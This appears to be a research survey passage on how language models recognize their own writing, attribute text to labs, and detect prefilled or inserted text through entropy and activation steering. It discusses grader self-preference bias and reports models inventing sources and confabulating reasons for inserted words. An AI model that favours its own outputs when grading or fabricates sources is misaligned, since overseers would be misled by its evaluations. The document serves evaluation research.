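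The analysis cannot show where the resemblance came from. A lab might train on Claude's outputs deliberately, or collect web pages that contain them, or buy data from a supplier who used Claude. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* notes that the lineages of current models are already deeply entangled. Its test for distillation compares the suspected model with a reference, such as an earlier model from the same family. A simple score of this kind for a teacher $T$ is

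$$s(T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T}\left[\ln p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)-\ln p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\right],$$

the average gain in log-probability that the newer model gives to $T$'s answers. A generally better model may gain on every candidate's text, so what matters is whether one teacher stands out. The published method recovers the true teacher with near-perfect accuracy in its experiments. Comparing Kimi K3 with earlier Kimi models follows the same logic, but with cited traits in place of probabilities.

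*Who Taught You That?* (2025) tried to identify a distilled model's teacher from a set of candidates. Neither the similarity between the distilled model's outputs and each candidate's nor the perplexity of the distilled model's text under each candidate was enough to identify the teacher reliably. More abstract templates of the text were a fairly strong signal of which candidate was the teacher.

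Attribution also depends on which answers are allowed. Ko and colleagues' method, which could choose only Claude, GPT or Gemini, assigned most of Kimi-K2.6's texts to Claude. Fable 5.2, which could name any developer, named Kimi's developer, Moonshot, for 77% of its sample of K2.6 texts. A text can be closer to Claude's writing than to GPT's or Gemini's and still be recognizable as Kimi's. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out a similar limitation in an earlier classifier, which assigns every response to a candidate teacher and has no built-in way to reject them all.

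### The cues that detectors cite

Desai and colleagues pooled the detectors' explanations into a writing profile of each large lab, based on cues that came up much more often for that lab than for the others. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon largely agreed on the main traits:

| Lab and model | Habits of writing | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Hedged claims, open admission of gaps in the evidence, aphorisms, clipped dialogue in stories | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item of a list |
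| Anthropic's Claude | Charitable treatment of opposing views, dry wit, quiet endings | Spaces around dashes |
| Google's Gemini | Stacked adjectives, intensifiers, clichés, invented sources and quotations in news articles | Curly and straight quotation marks in the same text |

Fable 5.2 correctly identified one story as the work of Gemini 3 Flash, stating 40% confidence. It cited the short, aphoristic endings but added that these could fit several models. It gave more weight to a mix of curly and straight apostrophes with stray spaces after them. Such small traces can be quite specific. For example, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 used non-ASCII characters (those not on a basic English keyboard) unusually often.

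A detector may list plausible cues that did not lead to its answer. The published profiles draw only on texts for which the detector named the right lab. A detector that chose Claude for some other reason and then listed common descriptions of Claude would also produce a consistent profile. The answer was the same for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 but the cues differed, which counts against the idea that detectors merely repeat such a list. The explanations therefore depend at least partly on the text, but the answer may still depend on something else.

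Desai and colleagues tested whether models rely on dates when telling human from AI writing. Of Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts, 9.5% cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. The researchers then replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. This changed at most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on the prose and at most four on the ideas, no more than rerunning the same prompt on the original text did. So Opus 5.5's verdicts rarely depended on the date, although its explanations sometimes gave it as a reason. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did rely on dates, and 29 of its verdicts on the ideas switched from human to AI when the years were changed.

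Two other results from that task support the same conclusion. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol for structured reasoning raised its accuracy on who had the ideas from 92.0% to 96.6%, but barely changed its accuracy on who wrote the prose (from 88.8% to 88.5%), so its judgment of prose apparently didn't depend on the written list of evidence. When two detectors explained their verdicts on the same document, the verdicts on the prose matched about 97% of the time, but the overlap between the factors they called decisive was only 0.63 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

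A corresponding test for lab names would remove the spaces around Claude's dashes, or make Gemini's quotation marks uniform, and check whether the answer changes. Trained classifiers remained accurate without any punctuation or markup, so the rest of the text also contains enough evidence to identify the source. A prompted detector may well use the same range of evidence but mention only the parts that are easy to describe.

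### Knowing a lab's style without recognizing oneself

A student as capable as Fable 5.2 can tell Claude's prose from GPT's before training on any grades. If a grader gives Claude an extra half point, the student only has to connect the half point to a distinction it can already make, rather than learn Claude's style from the scores. The mechanism that Burns and colleagues hoped would bring out a strong model's knowledge of the task could also bring out its knowledge of each writer's style.

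DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rarely named the right lab, but a student that is equally poor at naming sources could still learn which texts earn the extra half point. It only needs to detect some difference between those texts and the rest. A student that relies on a general impression of Claude's style might also give the half point to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, regardless of how the grader scored them. Desai and colleagues trained no models, so their results show what abilities a student could have before training but not what it would learn.

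A model can also name the right lab for its own text without recognizing the text as its own. Claude Opus 5.5 was both a detector and one of the 34 writers. It attributed 62 of its own 74 texts to Anthropic but never named itself as the author. Gemini 4 Argon, a model from another company, did better, attributing 71 of the 74 texts to Anthropic, and Fable 5.2 attributed 72.

Models also showed no visible advantage in identifying texts from their own lab, even though they write similar text themselves. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon were each slightly less accurate on texts from their own lab than on those from the other two large labs. GPT-6.1 Sol was most accurate on OpenAI's texts, at 82.7%, but it answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text. Knowing Claude's style is enough to name Anthropic, and any model can learn that style by reading.

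## Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Claude Opus 5.5 never named itself as the author of its own texts, but a model can fail at that because it has not learned the name of its own release. Answering "Did you write this?" does not require knowing any model names. Researchers who asked models this question reached contradictory conclusions, partly because they asked it in different ways.

### Recognition without self-knowledge

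Panickssery and colleagues use "self-recognition" to mean only that a model can tell its own outputs from other texts. In their experiments, the same model writes a summary in response to one prompt and identifies authors in response to another. It has no memory of the first task during the second, so it can use only the text and whatever its weights contain about how it writes.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for saying that a model is aware of one of its internal states. The model's description of the state must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The model must not be able to infer the description from its own earlier output. It must also represent the state as its own, rather than just say a word because it has an impulse to say it.

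A recognition test cannot meet the condition about output, because the model's own output is the evidence. Another model that has read enough of the first model's text might identify it just as well.

### One text or two

In Panickssery and colleagues' *pairwise* test, the prompt contains a news article and two summaries of it, one by the model being tested and one by another model or a person. The user explains that some of the summaries are by the model and some by others, and asks which one the model wrote. The model must answer "1" or "2". As in their test of preferences, the researchers average the model's confidence in the right answer over both orders:

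$$s_{\text{pair}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p(1)}{p(1)+p(2)}+\frac{p'(2)}{p'(1)+p'(2)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of each answer when the model's own summary comes first, and $p'$ is the probability when it comes second. A model that always gives "1" a probability of 90% scores $(0.9+0.1)/2=0.5$, the same as chance. A model that gives its own summary a probability of 90% in first position and 30% in second scores 0.6.

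In the *individual* test, the model sees a single summary and answers "Yes" or "No". To put the results on the same scale, the researchers take the model's confidence in "Yes" for its own summary and for the other summary of the same article, and compute a normalized score:

$$s_{\text{single}}=\frac{c_{\text{own}}}{c_{\text{own}}+c_{\text{other}}}$$

The normalized score depends heavily on how readily a model claims to have written a text. A model that is 4% confident it wrote its own summary and 2% confident it wrote the other scores 0.67, even though it would answer "No" to both. With confidences of 96% and 94%, the gap is the same but the score is only 0.505. GPT-4 was extremely reluctant to claim any summary, including its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim everything, so the same small difference in confidence gives GPT-4 a much higher score than the other two.

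### GPT-4 and the weaker models

Panickssery and colleagues used 1,000 articles from each of two news collections. The models summarized articles from one collection in a single sentence of at most 30 words and articles from the other in three or four short highlights. The researchers gave all summaries the same punctuation and initial capitals as the human ones, so that the models could not rely on those features. The table shows how often each model picked its own summary in the pairwise test.

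| Model | Summaries | Right in both orders (%) | Wrong in both orders (%) | Answer changed with the order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | One sentence | 53.8 | 15.1 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4 | Highlights | 59.5 | 2.2 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | One sentence | 26.9 | 14.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Highlights | 14.9 | 23.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 2 | One sentence | 8.7 | 8.1 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 | Highlights | 0 | 0 | 100 |

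The paper reports an overall accuracy of 73.5% for GPT-4 against the two other models and humans. Counting each answer that changed with the order as half right gives nearly the same figure, 74%. On the highlights, GPT-3.5 was wrong more often than right, and Llama 2's answers depended entirely on the order.

All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones. Llama 2 succeeded only in this comparison, and GPT-3.5 had difficulty telling its summaries from GPT-4's. In the individual test, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance. Its normalized score on the one-sentence summaries was 0.71 against humans, 0.64 against Llama 2, 0.56 against Claude 2 and 0.53 against GPT-3.5. Much of its success therefore came from telling its own text from human text, which it could do by recognizing machine writing in general.

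The paper claims over 90% accuracy after fine-tuning for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Its detailed results support this better for GPT-3.5, whose average confidence in the right answer rose to 0.90 on the one-sentence summaries and 0.96 on the highlights. The highest average listed for Llama 2 is 0.79, up from about 0.5 before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 also improved on the type of summary it had not trained on, reaching 0.74 to 0.76.

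Fine-tuning trains the model to classify texts, with "mine" as one of the labels, so the high accuracy doesn't show that the model could recognize its own summaries before fine-tuning.

### Models that fail the test

Other researchers found little or no self-recognition. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023), cited by Panickssery and colleagues, tested models on pairs of ten-sentence fables. GPT-3.5 was more accurate than GPT-4, which was right less than half the time.

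*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) treated self-recognition as a security problem and tested whether models could pick out their own answer from a set of alternatives. The models tended to pick the answer they judged best, regardless of which model had written it.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to 20 prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. All ten models then judged all the texts, one at a time, in two tasks. In the first, they answered yes or no when asked if they had written the text. In the second, they chose the writer from a list of the ten models.

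Other models wrote 90% of the texts, so always answering "no" would give 90% accuracy. The ten models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered "yes", while GLM did so for nearly half of the texts. Gemini mostly answered "yes" to the long texts. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, about what a model would get by always answering "yes".

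When choosing from the list, the models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Only five of the ten ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four as the author of a long one. The models chose a GPT or Claude model for 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones, although GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts.

In their written reasoning, the models often described GPT and Claude as the most advanced models and linked good writing to them. GLM, a Chinese model, reasoned that a Chinese model's English might show certain patterns or limitations. GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a candidate because it believed OpenAI had not released it yet. In the yes-or-no task, GPT-5 leaned towards "no", reasoning that it was unwise to claim authorship without certainty. These explanations fit the pattern of guesses, but they may not reflect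 what determined the answers.

### A high score without recognition

A model that always claims the text it thinks best can fail one recognition test and pass another. Suppose model A cannot recognize its own text at all and always claims the better of two answers. If A's answer is better in 80% of pairs with B, 70% of pairs with C and 70% of pairs with a human writer, A is right about 73% of the time. That is as good as GPT-4's result, and swapping the order of the answers doesn't lower A's accuracy.

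Testing B on the same pairs can reveal the rule of claiming the better answer. If B also follows this rule and agrees with A about quality, B is right in only 20% of the pairs, which adds up to 100% with A's 80%. If both models recognized their own text, each would be right more than half the time, and the sum would exceed 100%. However, a sum above 100% does not prove recognition, because each model might consider its own style better.

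Panickssery and colleagues' average scores are compatible with all the models following the same rule of claiming whichever summary is better. Under this rule, scores for comparisons between models average 0.5, so any excess over 0.5 has to come from comparisons with human summaries. On the one-sentence summaries, the three models' average confidence in the right answer was 0.57, which the rule would produce if the models chose their own summary over the human one about 72% of the time. But GPT-4 told its summaries from Llama 2's no more easily than from GPT-3.5's, which is odd if it was only picking the better text and Llama 2 was the weakest writer.

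A control experiment in the same paper shows how easily a feature other than authorship can determine the model's answer. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to choose the longer of two sets of highlights, then asked it which set it had written. Its score fell from 0.48 to 0.17, meaning it usually claimed the other writer's text, presumably because that text was longer. A score of 0.17 separates the two sources about as well as 0.83 would, but here the model was apparently separating them by length.

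A better test would use pairs of answers that independent graders rate as equally good, or pairs in which each writer has the better answer equally often. A model that always picked the better answer as its own would then have an accuracy of 50%.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the model is shown one text or two. A general reluctance to claim authorship can hide a model's ability to recognize its own writing when it judges a single text. When it compares two texts, the reluctance affects both equally and cancels out.

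Suppose a model answers "yes" for 30% of its own texts and 10% of everyone else's. In Bai and colleagues' yes-or-no task, where one text in ten is the model's own, it would be right on 30% of its own texts and 90% of the others, or 84% overall. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. But if the first model had to choose between one of its own texts and another model's, it could pick the one that would get a "yes" and guess at random when both or neither would. It would then be right 60% of the time.

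Bai and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims. It was below 30% for every model. The model in the example would have an F1 score of 27%, so the low scores don't rule out that models have some ability to recognize their own texts. The task with the list of ten gives stronger evidence of failure, at least for the models that never chose themselves. A model that names itself for every text doesn't show recognition either, since it gets all of its own texts right and all the others wrong.

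Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, found similar failures on single texts with three models of about 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 39.4% for Qwen, 48.7% for Llama and 48.8% for a DeepSeek model, compared with 50% for chance. Qwen's accuracy was 32.9% when the other texts came from ChatGPT. If the test contained equal numbers of both, Qwen labeled ChatGPT's texts as its own about 34 percentage points more often than texts it had actually written. It could distinguish the two to some extent but usually gave the wrong answer. This would happen if it treated quality as a sign of authorship and rated ChatGPT's texts higher.

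Zhou and colleagues used labeled examples to separate texts by the models' internal activations, then edited those activations to steer the answer. This raised average accuracy to between 66% and 88%. The information was therefore available inside the models, although their unedited answers didn't reflect it. As with fine-tuning, part of the improvement came from the labels.

Text length doesn't explain the disagreement well. Longer texts give a classifier more evidence, but GPT-4 had some success with sentences of up to 30 words, and the models Bai and colleagues tested did worse on 500-word texts than on 100-word ones. The longer texts seem mainly to have changed how readily some of those models claimed authorship.

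The task and the source of the other texts probably matter more. Panickssery and colleagues included human summaries, which every model distinguished from its own most easily, while Bai and colleagues used only texts by language models. Summaries leave less room for a distinctive style than essays or stories do, so the task should have made recognition harder for GPT-4.

Newer models don't automatically do better. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 but almost never said it had written a text, and developers may have trained newer models to be more careful about such claims. Models now know more about other models' styles, since Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 60% of texts without being given a list of candidates. A model with that knowledge could do well on these tests if it also knew which style was its own.

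### A direction that controls the claim

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) studied the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. Zhou and colleagues report that the chat model recognized its own text across several kinds of tasks, while the base model did no better than chance on single texts, with accuracy below 50.3% on all four collections. Post-training may give the chat model a consistent style that it can learn to recognize. Alternatively, the base model may be able to detect its own text but fail to say so because it hasn't been trained to answer questions.

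Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for the chat model's judgment in its activations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token at each layer. They found a *direction*, a particular pattern in those numbers, that was linked to claims of authorship. They could add a multiple of this pattern $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model read a text:

$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

When $\alpha$ was positive, the model answered that it had written the text, and when $\alpha$ was negative, it answered that it hadn't, regardless of the real author. The direction therefore helps cause the answer, but steering along it doesn't make the model better at recognizing its own text. For example, if a model labels 60% of its own texts and 40% of other texts as its own, its accuracy is 60% on equal numbers of each. If steering raises those rates to 95% and 90%, its accuracy falls to 52.5%.

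According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Ackerman and Panickssery ruled out some stylistic cues but did not establish how the model judges whether it wrote a text.

### Tests published in 2026

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, including self-recognition. The self-recognition task, adapted from Laine and colleagues (2024), starts with the first 128 characters of a human-written text. The model continues this fragment and later sees its own continuation and the original one, labeled as the work of "Entity 1" and "Entity 2".

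The task has two versions, each with a 50% chance of guessing right. In the first, the model must say which entity it is. In the second, it sees another pair of texts and must match each one to an entity. A model can do this matching by comparing styles, without knowing which style is its own. Even in the first version, the model only needs to recognize which text reads like machine writing, because the other entity is always human.

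Li and colleagues report that nearly all models beat chance across the abilities they tested. On most abilities, the average model covered 22% to 46% of the distance from chance to a perfect score. If self-recognition falls in that range, average accuracy on it was between 61% and 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50% on every ability. In a small pilot, all three human participants scored 100% on self-recognition. The newest models in the benchmark date from August 2025.

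Another test is whether a model recognizes messages it wrote earlier in the same conversation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examined 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. In 13 of them, internal representations distinguished the model's own messages from other text. Only seven of those 13 recognized their own messages, and none of the other 12 models did.

The strongest recent result is for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a somewhat older model. G. followed Ackerman and Panickssery's procedure with about 30 one-sentence summaries per condition. The model assigned a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own summaries and near zero to having written the human ones. It also correctly classified famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, even though it can predict them very well.

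But the model was about as confident that it had written the base model's summaries as it was about its own. G. suggests that it recognizes these as something it could have produced. So the model distinguishes machine summaries from human ones very well, but doesn't distinguish its own from those of a closely related model.

G. also had Llama write summaries under instructions such as "You are a pirate", then asked the model without those instructions whether it had written them. On average, it gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the summaries from the librarian role, but only 0.05 for those from the pirate role, although the same weights had produced both. When the model had the same role for writing and evaluating, the average probability was 0.78. In the pirate role, it gave a probability of 0.97 that it had written the dragon's summaries, but in the dragon role it gave only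 0.30 for the pirate's.

Llama therefore identifies text as its own when the style fits its current role, rather than whenever its weights produced it. If the grader in the running case recognizes text in this way, it could mistake a related model's answers for its own and fail to recognize its own answers when a prompt has changed their style.

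## Signs of self-recognition in a model's probabilities and internal states

A model may say "No" whenever someone asks whether it wrote a text, yet process its own text differently from other text. Recognition is *explicit* if it appears in the model's answers about authorship, and *implicit* if it appears as a difference in next-word probabilities or activations while the model reads, without any question about authorship. Such a difference can also have other causes. Bai and colleagues concluded from the answers of ten models that stable self-recognition is absent, but answers can only be evidence against explicit recognition. A model grading a text doesn't have to name who wrote it, so an implicit difference could be enough to shift its scores.

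Differences in a model's activations between texts from different sources are easy to find. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 400 of its own texts, 400 human texts and 400 texts by ChatGPT, and its activations formed a separate cluster for each source. When the texts came with a question about authorship, the cluster for Qwen's own texts became more distinct, while the other two became harder to separate. Even so, most of Qwen's answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that information gets lost when the model converts its activations into word probabilities. This is doubtful, because the final layer produces far more word probabilities than it has activations, enough to preserve nearly all the information. More likely, the model doesn't use the information when it chooses between "Yes" and "No". The clusters alone don't show that Qwen recognizes its own texts, since the human and ChatGPT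 texts also formed clusters.

### Five models reading each other's answers

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, collected answers to 20 prompts, such as "What causes earthquakes?", from post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. Each model then read all the answers, and the researchers averaged its entropy, the spread of its next-token prediction, over the tokens. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers.

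Testing all five models as readers rules out the explanation that Llama just wrote plainer text, because all five would then have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers. If each reader's lowest entropy fell on a random writer, the chance of all five having it on their own answers would be 1 in 3,125.

Writing a text doesn't guarantee that a model will have lower entropy on it. Suppose model A gives "the" and "a" a probability of almost 50% each, so that its entropy is about 0.7. If a text by model B continues with "seventeen", A gave that word a very low probability, but A's entropy at that step is still 0.7. The unlikely word can raise A's entropy only at later steps, by making A less certain of what follows. The result therefore means that each model's confidence about the rest of a text depends on the preceding text.

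For models of about 70 billion parameters, the entropy gap between their own and others' text was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (entropy measured with natural logarithms). This is equivalent to having roughly 10% to 33% fewer equally likely next words at each point in their own text. The gap was smaller in smaller models and near zero at about 2 billion parameters, although each size class contained only two or three models.

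Llama's entropy also depended on the format, and was lowest when its own text appeared as the Assistant's turn, where a model's own replies go. But its own text still had lower entropy than the other texts when it appeared in the user's message, where a grader normally finds the answers it has to score.

To see when the gap arises in training, G. and Lindsey compared four stages of OLMo-3 32B. Each stage read its own answers and those of the same five models:

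| Stage of training | Own text as the Assistant's turn | Own text in the user's message or without chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No gap | No gap |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| Preference training | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| Reinforcement learning | Somewhat larger gap | Larger gap, with the biggest increase |

Fine-tuning and preference training used texts that the model had not generated during that training, so a model can develop the gap without training on its own outputs. G. and Lindsey found this surprising and cannot fully explain it.

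### How a surprising word affects the next prediction

Their proposed mechanism starts with the surprise of the latest token, $S=-\ln p(w)$, where $p(w)$ is the probability the model gave it. The model represents this surprise internally and becomes more confident when it is low. To test the relationship, G. and Lindsey fixed a context in which the model had entropy $H$, appended one more or less likely token, and measured the new entropy $H'$. The results fit

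$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta.$$

Tokens drawn from the model's own distribution have an average surprise of $H$, so $S-H$ is how far a token's surprise is above that average. If $a$ were 0.2 and $\beta$ were 0, a token with twice the average surprise would raise the entropy by 20%, and a token with exactly the average surprise would leave it unchanged.

The value of $a$ was similar for Llama in a chat and for both Llama and its base model reading web text. The value of $\beta$ was near zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was as surprising as expected. However, the researchers took the chat measurements only at the start of an answer, where the first word often determines how the sentence continues. This may account for part of the drop in entropy.

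For the causal test, they grouped Llama's activations by how surprising the incoming token was and averaged each group to get a typical pattern for each level of surprise. Then they shifted the activations in the first 40 of 80 layers halfway towards one of these patterns, without changing the text. Shifting towards low surprise lowered the entropy of the next prediction, and shifting towards high surprise raised it. Llama also has patterns that track its entropy, but shifting along those changed its entropy by at most 0.06 nats, over a range of 0.93.

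A model's own text contains few tokens to which it assigns very low probability, so this mechanism could keep its entropy low. But the base model has the mechanism too, and its entropy fell as it generated text at low temperature, which favors likely tokens. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training starts a cascade in which the model becomes more confident during the Assistant's turn, its answers then contain fewer low-probability tokens, and reading them makes it even more confident.

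### Noticing inserted text

A *prefill* is text that someone places at the start of a model's answer for the model to continue. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it found that food interesting, then prefilled its answer with "Haggis is", words that Llama itself writes when asked to describe haggis. Llama's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The same happened for all eight topics they tried, while the base model showed the opposite effect. The post-trained model apparently settles on a topic before it starts to write. Over 50 answers to each open question, it also stuck to one topic far more often than the base model did.

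Llama can report such insertions if asked. The researchers told it there was a 50% chance of a prefill and asked for its verdict after its answer. For the five topics where short prefills reliably led to detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the activations Llama had stored for the open question with those for the specific one, such as the request to describe haggis. The probability fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four.

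The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer, just before the verdict. Llama must therefore compare the answer with the stored activations just before it gives the verdict. The part of the replacement's effect that lay along the patterns for surprise and entropy didn't change the verdict on its own, and the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. So Llama's explicit detection of a prefill doesn't depend on the representation of surprise that changes its entropy.

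G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activations as Llama's intention to write about a certain topic, but those activations also contain the question. If the question is about haggis, an answer that opens with "Haggis is" fits the question regardless of what Llama had planned to write.

Lindsey's experiment on Claude Opus 4.1 gives better evidence that a model uses internal information about what it was about to say. The model read a sentence and had to name the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked afterwards, the model typically called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence. The model more often said that it had meant the word, and made up a reason for it. The pattern for an unrelated word had less effect, and adding the "bread"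 pattern after the inserted answer didn't lead the model to claim the word as its own.

The effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer, whereas Lindsey's other introspection tests worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. This also suggests that different kinds of self-report rely on different mechanisms.

Both experiments depend on activations from the conversation in which the answer appeared. A grader that is given its own answer in a new conversation doesn't have those activations, so it must rely on the text or work out again what it would have written.

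### Flagging an insertion and resisting it

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested newer models with text that contradicts their preferences. They first looked for everyday choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, on which a model gave the same answer to seven phrasings of the question. Then they inserted an argument for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

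When asked whether anyone had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these arguments, depending on where they were inserted, and never flagged an unaltered conversation. Its accuracy on equal numbers of altered and unaltered conversations would therefore be 55% to 68%. With more elaborate prompting, it flagged 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

A model can also *resist* an insertion by returning to its usual preference. In 32% to 40% of trials, Opus 4.5 either flagged the inserted text or resisted it, but not both. When the text was inserted at the start of its answer, it flagged the insertion but still followed it in 28% of trials, and resisted without flagging it in 12%. Across eight models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.08$).

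When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often but did not consistently resist it more. Detection therefore seems to depend more on style, and resistance on whether the text contradicts the model's preference. Resistance without detection need not indicate implicit recognition, because a model that prefers indie games can return to them no matter who wrote the argument against them.

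Some apparent detection also depends on accidental cues. In transcripts of coding tasks, several models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work, and Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had added. In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in otherwise identical conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when models were only asked to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement.

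### A marker for the model's own turn

Chat software puts a header before each message to mark it as coming from the user, the system or the model. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* tested how models react to the header alone. The researchers prepared 150 neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens and placed each one under all three headers. The models had not written any of these texts, so in this study a model's "own messages" are the ones under the model's header.

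To see whether the model's header made a special difference, the researchers compared the distances between the activations for the three versions of a text:

$$R=\frac{D_{\text{user, system}}}{\frac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{model, user}}+D_{\text{model, system}}\right)}$$

If the user and system versions are 1 apart and the model's version is 4 away from each, $R$ is 0.25. The researchers computed the same ratio for each of the other two headers. A layer carries a *self-index* if the model's header has the smallest ratio in at least 80% of the 75 test texts. The 13 of 25 models mentioned earlier have such a layer beyond the first third of their depth. If the self-index were unrelated to recognizing messages, the probability that all seven models that recognized their own messages would be among these 13 would be only 0.004, though models from the same developer are not fully independent cases.

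The researchers also tested whether the self-index causes the answers. They used six models, testing one both with and without reasoning. In each layer, they found the eight directions in which the two versions of a message differed most. They then edited the version under the model's header, replacing its values along those directions with the values from the user version. After this edit, no model claimed more than 7% of the messages as its own. The reverse edit made every model claim some user messages, but the effect ranged from 9% to 126% of the normal difference.

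In a number-guessing game, the edits also changed which role a model took, even though nobody asked it who sent the message that assigned the roles. The models therefore use the self-index for more than answering questions about authorship.

The marker can depend on small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's software adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier messages. Without that block, and with reasoning turned off, the probability that Qwen claimed such a message as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

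The header is a source label, so the study shows how models use that label, not whether they can recognize their own style. When a grader receives its own answer inside a user's message, the header marks the text as the user's. A strong self-index might even make the grader less likely to treat the answer as its own.

### Entropy and claims made in character

G. examined whether entropy predicts explicit claims of authorship, using summaries that Llama wrote in character. Llama wrote 30 summaries in each of 22 roles, then judged all of them in every role and as the default Assistant. The more the Assistant's entropy on a role's text exceeded that role's own entropy on it, the less often the Assistant claimed the text ($r=-0.81$ across the 22 roles).

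The same comparison between judge and writer failed when the judge was a distinctive role such as the pirate. A different quantity worked better, where $H_{\text{Assistant}}$ and $H_{\text{judge}}$ are the entropies of the Assistant and the judging role on the same text:

$$\Delta=H_{\text{Assistant}}-H_{\text{judge}}$$

In the pirate role, Llama tends to claim text that it reads with more confidence as a pirate than as the Assistant. This could explain why the pirate claims the dragon's summaries, since the pirate's and dragon's styles are both far from the Assistant's. When G. tried other roles as the reference instead of the Assistant, the Assistant remained among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive judges. The evidence is correlational, and a rule based on these measures predicted only about 22% of the variation in claims by judges that G. left out of the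 fitting.

G. also shifted Llama's activations along a direction linked to entropy. A strong shift towards low entropy raised the average probability Llama gave to having written a summary to about 0.99, for both its own summaries and human ones. A strong shift the other way lowered both averages to about 0.05. Shifting only the activations for the text before the summary had a similar effect, but shifting only those for the summary itself, in either direction, made Llama deny having written its own summaries. The direction therefore controls how likely Llama is to say it wrote a text, but does not help it identify its own texts.

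Entropy thus influences explicit claims about summaries but not explicit verdicts about prefills, so even explicit recognition probably involves several mechanisms.

### Recognition or predictable text

The entropy results may only mean that each model's own text is predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that models tend to have lower perplexity on their own outputs, and predictable text leads to low entropy even in a base model. If so, the model needs no representation of authorship, and equally predictable text by anyone else would have the same effect. This would also fit Llama identifying its base model's summaries as its own, if those were about as predictable to it as the ones it wrote.

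The absence of a gap in base models may not count against this explanation, even though their own text should be predictable to them too. Llama's base model was given answers written by its post-trained version rather than its own. OLMo's base model was given its own text, but that text was probably more varied than the polished chat answers it was compared with, which could have hidden a gap.

Another experiment by G. and Lindsey provides better evidence of recognition. They kept Llama and the chat format the same but replaced Llama's turns with text from a small Qwen model. At the same levels of surprise and entropy, Llama's activation patterns for its own text and for Qwen's lay in nearly unrelated directions. If only predictability mattered, the patterns should have been the same, so Llama distinguishes the two sources by something else. That could be a general sensitivity to style rather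 than recognition of its own text.

Llama labels famous texts as not its own even though it predicts them very well, so predictability can't explain its explicit claims about authorship. Even the single-candidate probability test would wrongly attribute such a text to Llama, because both the actual and the expected surprise are close to zero. Llama must be using other information, perhaps a memorized link between the text and its author.

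Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, also argue that self-recognition involves more than predictability. They present evidence that the chat model draws on experience with its own outputs from post-training, and that the direction controlling its claims of authorship is related to a concept of "self". According to G. and Lindsey, perplexity predicted that model's claims poorly. But these findings concern explicit answers, so the low entropy could still have a simpler cause.

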